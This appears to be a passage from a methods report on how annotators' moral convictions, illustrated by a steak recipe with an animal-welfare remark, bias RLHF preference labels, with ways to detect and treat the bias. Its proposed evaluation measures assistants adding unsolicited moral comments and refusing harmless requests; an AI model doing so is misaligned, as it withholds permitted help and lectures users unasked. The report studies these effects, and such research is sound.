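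Careless or arbitrary choices will make the effect of conviction look smaller than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If a fifth of the choices in the steak example were made at random, the estimated effect of conviction would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. Surveying annotators' convictions after the annotation is also a problem, because months of work on such prompts may have changed those convictions.

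### Checks on the conviction effect

People who think eating meat is wrong may differ from other annotators in age, education or politics, and those differences could produce the same pattern. One way epidemiologists deal with this problem is to use a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. Any effect that appears must then come from something else.

For labels, the natural negative control is a pair of responses that differ only in layout, with no moral comment in either. Conviction about meat shouldn't predict whether someone prefers a list. If it does, annotators with strong convictions probably differ from the others in a way the model doesn't account for, and the effect of conviction on preferences about welfare comments is doubtful too. Existing datasets contain few such pairs, but an auditor could approximate them by selecting pairs where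 the layout feature is large and every feature with moral content is zero.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a valid negative control. The suspected cause must not affect the control outcome, and the control outcome must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Layout probably meets the first condition, but it meets the second only in part. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists varied with age, education and gender, so a layout check could detect bias from those sources. The preference for lists doesn't appear among those that varied significantly with politics, so conviction could pass the check even if the real cause were political.

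A second control, annotators' preference for technology-based solutions, could help with that. This preference did vary with politics, and it has no obvious connection with the ethics of meat. An auditor could also check whether conviction predicts choices between a recipe that recommends a smart thermometer and one that recommends pressing the steak with a finger.

Bots and colleagues also advise deciding in advance what counts as no effect. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because a small study can miss a real bias. The company might instead require the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on layout choices to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. An effect of 0.2 would move an evenly split choice to about 55 percent. With two equal groups at c = 1 and c = −1, about 770 independent labels per group would give an interval of roughly ±0.1 around the estimate.

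Passing a negative control test does not rule out bias. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that two opposite biases can cancel out and leave a result near zero. A bias can also affect the control but not the outcome of interest.

The model should therefore include politics directly. Suppose 400 of 500 annotators with strong convictions lean left, as do 100 of 500 with weak convictions. Suppose also that left-leaning annotators choose the welfare comment 75 percent of the time and everyone else 25 percent, whatever they think about meat. Then 65 percent of the strong group and 35 percent of the weak group will choose it. A regression without politics would estimate a conviction effect of about 0.6, while one that includes it would correctly estimate zero.

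Attitude importance needs the same treatment, since Skitka and colleagues distinguish moral convictions from attitudes that are merely strong. But an importance score doesn't show which side a person is on, and a devoted steak eater may consider the subject as important as a vegan does. The analyst should therefore multiply the score by 1 for people who oppose eating meat and by −1 for people who favour it. The model should also include how much each person likes meat. As Luttrell and Togans point out, one person may reject meat because producing it seems immoral and another because it tastes bad.

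Moral conviction has passed such a test before. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* describes a conformity experiment in which students' moral conviction about torture predicted how well they resisted a majority, even after researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

These controls can also remove too much. If people consider an issue important because they moralize it, holding importance constant hides part of the effect of conviction. Reporting the estimate with and without the controls would therefore be sensible. An effect that drops from 0.9 to 0.7 is still good evidence that conviction matters, while one that drops to zero leaves the question open.

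Chance can also create false effects, especially if annotators didn't all judge the same pairs. In one dataset, Maurer and colleagues' model linked Hindu annotators with lower hate ratings for texts full of slang and misspellings, but more Hindu annotators than usual had happened to receive such texts. Maurer and colleagues also split the annotators of D3CODE, who came from 21 countries, into random halves. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, including the effect of caring about harm to others. An auditor should check that annotators with strong and weak convictions saw similar pairs, and repeat the analysis on two random halves of the workforce.

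### Labels without annotator identities

Many datasets record only the choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two options identify the average preference for that pair, but not how much annotators persistently disagree with one another, or how many had no preference and chose only because the task forced them to.

The 46 percent in the steak example could arise in very different ways.

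| What annotators do | Two different people disagree | The same person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the welfare comment 46% of the time | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Half pick it 67% of the time and half 25% | 49.7% | 40.9% |
| 46% always pick it and 54% never do | 49.7% | 0% |
| 92% have no preference and toss a coin, and 8% never pick it | 49.7% | 46.0% |

With one anonymous label per person, only the middle column is observable, and it is the same in every row, so collecting more labels of this kind wouldn't help.

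Repeated labels from the same annotators would help. Saravanan and colleagues showed that the gap between the two kinds of disagreement equals half the variance of annotators' average choices, when each choice is scored as 1 or −1. In the second row, the gap is 8.8 points. Measuring how many people have no preference instead requires letting annotators declare a tie or abstain. The researchers derived both results mathematically and checked them only on simulated data.

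The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their stable preferences are taken into account. Annotators who remember their first choice may repeat it, which would make disagreement between people look more persistent than it is. Fatigue could also make two answers from the same session agree, so it would be better to collect them on different days. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort labels.

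Repeated labels require only a code that links labels from the same person, not names. But even measuring persistent disagreement perfectly wouldn't reveal its cause. Every figure would be the same if the two groups in the second row differed in how much they enjoy a friendly aside rather than in their convictions about meat.

A company that has deleted the codes can't restore the link by surveying its workforce. Suppose an anonymous survey found that half of the annotators object to eating meat. If they had supplied half of the labels, anywhere from zero to 92 percent of their labels could have favoured the welfare comment, with the other annotators' labels bringing the overall share to 46 percent.

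## What to do with labels that carry moral reactions

Suppose a company finds that its annotators' convictions about meat affected their judgments of writing quality. It can keep the labels and document the problem, collect separate scores for quality and moral acceptability, relabel some pairs, drop or downweight some annotators, or model groups and individuals separately. Nobody appears to have compared these options on labels known to carry moral reactions, so the evidence comes from experiments on toxicity, harm and acceptability. The choice also depends on what the labels are for, since moral reactions don't need removing if annotators were asked to give them.

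### One pair, several treatments

Suppose 100 annotators say which of the two steak responses is better written, and the company somehow knows all their reasons. Response A is the plain recipe, and B adds the remark about the animal. Sixty annotators choose A, 36 because it is shorter and 24 because they object to lecturing. The other 40 choose B, 30 because it is friendlier and 10 because they think eating meat is wrong.

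| Treatment | Labels for A | Labels for B | Best-fitting score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Drop all 34 labels with a moral reason | 36 | 30 | 0.18 |
| Drop only the 10 from people who object to meat | 60 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Change those 10 labels from B to A | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Drop everyone who switches when asked again | 42 | 25 | 0.52 |

The last row assumes that people with a moral reason always repeat their choice and that half of the others switch.

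If the 34 people with moral reasons would otherwise have split as the rest did, the correct difference is 0.18. Dropping only the objections to meat leaves the reward model further from that figure than keeping every label, because the two convictions had partly offset each other. Dropping inconsistent annotators also makes matters worse here, since it raises the share of labels with a moral reason from 34 to 51 percent.

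Real companies rarely know the reasons, so they have to choose between cruder versions of these treatments.

| Option | What it preserves | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and document | Every judgment | Nothing, but the contamination stays | Developers train on the labels without reading the notes |
| Separate scores | Both judgments, kept apart | Time and money, since old labels can't be split | The moral reaction affects the quality score too |
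| Relabel selected pairs | The size of the dataset | The annotators' original choices | The company's own view replaces theirs |
| Filter or reweight annotators | The judgments of those who remain | Everything else the others had to say | The filter selects people with a particular outlook |
| Model groups or individuals | Disagreement between people | Data, since each model has fewer labels | Group membership is a poor guide to conviction |

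### Keeping the labels and documenting them

Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's choice, along with information about who the annotators are, instead of a single combined label. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first included only the mean of its annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. When a single decision is unavoidable, Xu and colleagues suggest following the courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

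For the steak pair, the company would record 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the exact question, any written reasons, and a warning that conviction about meat predicted the choices. It should keep this record whichever other option it chooses, so that it can check or reverse the other changes later. Convictions are sensitive personal information, so it shouldn't publish them in a form that identifies anyone.

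Documentation doesn't change what a reward model learns. Anyone who trains on these labels will still get a difference of about 0.41.

### Combining several labels on one pair

Developers often collect a few labels per pair and combine them before training, which can strengthen the effect of a moral reaction. Suppose a company has many pairs like the steak pair, each labeled by three annotators, and every annotator has a 60 percent chance of choosing A.

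| Training data | Pairs kept | Share of labels for A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual labels | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs triples the difference. Part of the majority for A came from people who object to lecturing, so their conviction now has more weight, while the views of the 10 people who object to meat are almost absent from the data.

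The best experiment on how such choices affect a trained model is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali and colleagues. About three participants rated each of 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Many of the responses were offensive because they came from a model without safety filters. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven small open models on each version by direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

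| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Training on all 5,475 individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. A vote discards information about how strongly people feel, and this is a more likely explanation than the smaller number of ratings, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and worked almost as well as keeping them all. Quantity could still account for some of the advantage. The poor result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret, because requiring unanimity left fewer examples to train on.

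Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. Their experiment supports this for toxicity, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its annotators better. It might also lecture users more, which the researchers didn't measure. A company worried about moral comment in recipes can learn from this study that the method of combining labels matters, but not which method is best for its purpose.

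### Scoring quality and acceptability separately

With separate scores, an annotator who thinks eating meat is wrong could rate two steak recipes 4 out of 5 for clarity and mark both as morally unacceptable. A forced choice between the recipes can't record that the annotator finds both unacceptable.

People seem able to rate the same response well on one quality and badly on another. Ali and colleagues' participants rated each response on five qualities after reading a definition of each. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 percent as toxic and 33.5 percent as stereotypically biased. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scores were independent, because a moral objection could still have lowered someone's helpfulness rating without turning it from good to bad.

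Researchers can also use separate judgments to measure how much forcing a single winner exaggerates the differences between responses. When Chua and colleagues let people accept or reject each of three responses, the first response had majority support on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. When they kept only one winner per prompt, the first won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14, even though the second had more total acceptances than the first (220 against 212). Ties are common with only three judges per prompt, so a rule that breaks ties in favour of the first response would explain much of its lead.

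Training a model on one score can also change how it does on another, even when the two were collected separately. In a further experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, emotional awareness ratings, or both pooled. Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, while pooling lowered it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness rose by about 0.08 with either its own ratings or the pooled ones. Training on emotional awareness ratings alone also reduced toxicity, by roughly 0.15. Similarly, an assistant trained only on clarity scores could make fewer moral comments if annotators tend to find responses without them clearer.

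The company still has to decide how to use the acceptability score. It could train on clarity for ordinary recipes and send any response that many people find unacceptable to someone who can revise the guidelines. Combining the two scores would again mix clarity and moral reactions in one number, and collecting acceptability scores without using them would waste money.

This option suits future annotation best. To apply it to old data, the company would have to pay people to judge the pairs again.

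### Relabelling selected pairs

Relabelling works well when a developer already knows which response is right. Movva and colleagues, for example, reversed votes against refusing harmful requests and greatly improved a reward model's safety. But nobody knows in advance which steak recipe is better written. If the company reversed all 40 votes for B, it would also overrule the 30 people who simply found B friendlier. Every label would then favor A, so the best-fitting score difference would have no upper limit.

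It would be safer to send the pair to new annotators, with the criteria and instructions proposed for new annotation tasks. The company should choose which pairs to recheck by their content, such as a moral comment in one response, and not by which response won. If it rechecks only pairs in which the response with the moral comment won, it will correct mistakes that favoured such comments but miss mistakes against them.

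### Filtering for consistency

Filtering annotators by moral view is openly selective, so a company may prefer to remove those who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues make the most developed case for this, starting from a problem in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues think some preference labels also reflect no real opinion, and they distinguish four types of response.

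| Type | What it reflects | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real view, only a need to answer | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude or downweight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
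| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about insurrection | Use for training |

Four proposed tests aim to distinguish an annotator's genuine preferences from other answers. Annotators with a genuine preference should answer similarly when they see the same item again later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the two responses appear in reverse order. They should also take a coherent position across different items about the same value.

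A label shaped by a moral reaction can pass all four tests. Someone who reads "better written" as "better for animals" will still choose B a week later, when the wording changes, or when the responses switch sides of the screen, and will choose similar responses about veal. Under this scheme, the label counts as a genuine preference and the company should train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect people who consistently apply their own reading of a criterion. Someone who mildly preferred A for its brevity is more likely to fail. Filtering could therefore remove mild tastes and keep moral convictions, as in the last row of the first steak table.

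#### The tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 pairs. Many weren't real contradictions, because only 65 pairs had identical prompts and responses, and only 44 of those had responses from the same model. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine preference.

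The sample is small, and the cases overlap, since three different scores for one greeting make three pairs. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. But they used the type of content to help decide the category, so this pattern is partly a result of their method. They also examined only contradictions, so the 57 percent classified as non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of all annotations.

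No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the comparison used seven pairs of similar prompts. Three of the pairs were judged to be equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7 percent of the 281 comparisons on those three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on the 100-point scale. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

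The rate was 5 percent for the pair of questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, 22 percent for the pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 24 percent for the reactor pair. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may reasonably have disagreed. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, and only the first asked for a rapid change. Even so, a jump from 100 to 0 is hard to explain as a considered judgment.

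#### Why the filter could favour stricter judges

To study filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and computed an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

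A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts picked at random. The 13-point gap in harm ratings comes from using this ratio to split the annotators into more and less consistent halves. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, who judged a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Their headline figure, that filtering flips 18.6 percent of majority verdicts, seems too high. Their appendix shows that, of 150 prompts, panels drawn only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 (11.3 percent), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11 (7.3 percent). The 18.6 percent looks like the sum of the two. Keeping only the consistent half would then flip about one verdict in nine, which is still a large effect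 for what seems a neutral quality check.

The stricter judges whom the filter keeps may also hold stronger moral convictions, because the measure favors people who give similar ratings to prompts on the same topic. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about guns, ranging from how to buy one legally to how to smuggle them. The first gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second, who thinks guns are wrong, gives 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. If random sets of five prompts have a variance of 1,000 for both people, dividing the variance of the gun ratings by 1,000 gives a ratio of 1.0 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The filter would keep the second annotator, while the first annotator's ratings look random by this measure even though they rise with the danger of the prompts.

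This case is plausible because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. People who condemn a whole topic would tend to have low ratios and high harm ratings, and so would anyone who hurried through the task and judged prompts by their subject.

The available evidence gives little support to the inference that consistent annotators are moralizers. The three psychological factors from PluriHarms, which partly reflect moral values, predicted the inconsistency ratio as poorly as demographics and politics did. None of these measures moral conviction about guns or any other theme, so the analysis could have missed a link. To check for one, researchers would need to ask annotators about their moral convictions on each theme and compare the answers with their inconsistency ratios.

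Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting improves a reward model. Reweighting is less drastic than filtering because it multiplies each annotator's contribution to the training penalty by a reliability score instead of removing it. If the company gave half weight to the people who switched on the steak pair, the difference would be 0.45, compared with 0.41 for keeping everyone and 0.52 for dropping them. The error would be in the same direction as the error from dropping them, but smaller.

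Repeated items are still worth collecting, because they help identify people who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A company could repeat mostly neutral pairs, such as two plain recipes that differ clearly in quality, so that the check doesn't favor annotators with strong convictions. Before dropping anyone, it should check whether the remaining group would be stricter than the full group or hold different views about meat and lecturing.

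### Modelling groups and individuals

The company could instead train one reward model for people who object to eating meat, which would favour B, and another for people who object to lecturing, which would favour A. This makes sense for giving users the kind of assistant they want, but little sense for judging writing quality, because the clarity of a recipe shouldn't depend on the reader's view of animals.

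Demographic groups would be a poor substitute for groups based on conviction. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives, White and Black participants, and women and men. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. But members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

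The comparison also depended on how GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness. Conservative participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than liberals had, so they may have applied a different standard. A model trained on their ratings could meet that standard and still get a low score from GPT-4o-mini, so members of a group need to evaluate the model trained on their ratings.

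Modelling individuals avoids the assumption that groups agree, and it improved predictions of the PluriHarms ratings. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tests a model on the same dataset, giving it the prompt and a profile of the annotator's demographic and psychological traits. Such a profile may not help much with the steak pair, since it could describe a person's general values without mentioning meat. A company could also follow Movva and colleagues in personalizing only features like layout, and keep moral comment the same for everyone.

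A company that uses separate models also has to decide which one answers a new user. Someone who asks for a steak recipe hasn't revealed whether they object to lecturing. If the company defaults to the average of the models, it is using a single score again.

### Testing the adjustment by training

Whichever adjustment a company chooses, it can find out what the change does by training on the labels before and after. The test below is a proposal. It needs three assistants trained from the same base model with the same settings, because base models bring values of their own from pretraining:

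- one trained on the original labels;
- one trained on the adjusted labels;
- a control, for which the company makes the same kind of change to an equal number of randomly chosen labels.

Without the control, the company couldn't tell the effect of removing moral reactions from the effect of having fewer or noisier labels. It should repeat the training with several random seeds, and preferably on a second base model. In Ali and colleagues' study, training on unanimous ratings lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 5.5 points, while most of the other models' scores barely changed.

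The three assistants then answer the same new prompts, which should include at least four kinds:

1. ordinary requests, such as one for a quick steak dinner, to count unsolicited moral comments;
2. requests that call for a moral view or a warning, such as whether it is wrong to eat steak, or how to cook a rare steak for someone who is pregnant;
3. clearly harmful requests, to see whether the assistant refuses them;
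4. harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to sharpen a carving knife, to see whether it refuses those too.

Raters who don't know which assistant wrote each response should count the moral comments and refusals, and rate helpfulness and safety separately. The raters should include people who object to eating meat and people who object to lecturing. The company should report each group's scores separately, because a small rise in average helpfulness could hide a large loss for one group. Xu and colleagues suggest a related measure called minority regret, which is how much worse a model serves a minority than the best model for that group would.

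| Result, compared with the original and the control | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fewer moral comments on ordinary requests, with no loss on the other prompts | The adjustment removed mostly unwanted reactions |
| Fewer moral comments on ordinary requests, but also evasive answers to moral questions or missing warnings | It removed wanted judgments as well |
| More help with harmful requests | It removed wanted judgments about safety |
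| More refusals of harmless requests | The remaining labels are stricter, as might happen after filtering for consistency |
| The same change in the adjusted model and the control | The change had little to do with moral reactions |
| No difference among the three | The labels had little influence, or the test was too small |

The second and third results would show that the adjustment went too far. Suppose unsolicited comments on recipes fall from 10 to 5 percent, but the share of appropriate warnings to pregnant users falls from 90 to 70 percent, while the control stays at 90. The company should then restore the labels, or limit the adjustment to pairs in which the comment doesn't affect anyone's safety. Better average ratings for helpfulness wouldn't make up for this, because most users aren't pregnant and would never notice the missing warning.

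The test has to be fairly large, because detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 prompts per assistant by the formula for comparing two percentages, and many adjustments will have smaller effects. Ali and colleagues replaced one group's ratings entirely with another's and moved the scores by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so changing a few labels scattered across many topics may have no measurable effect. Reversing the votes on harmful requests changed a reward model much more, probably because those votes all concerned the same behaviour. The company should therefore test most heavily on the kinds of prompts whose labels it changed, and include enough others to notice damage elsewhere.
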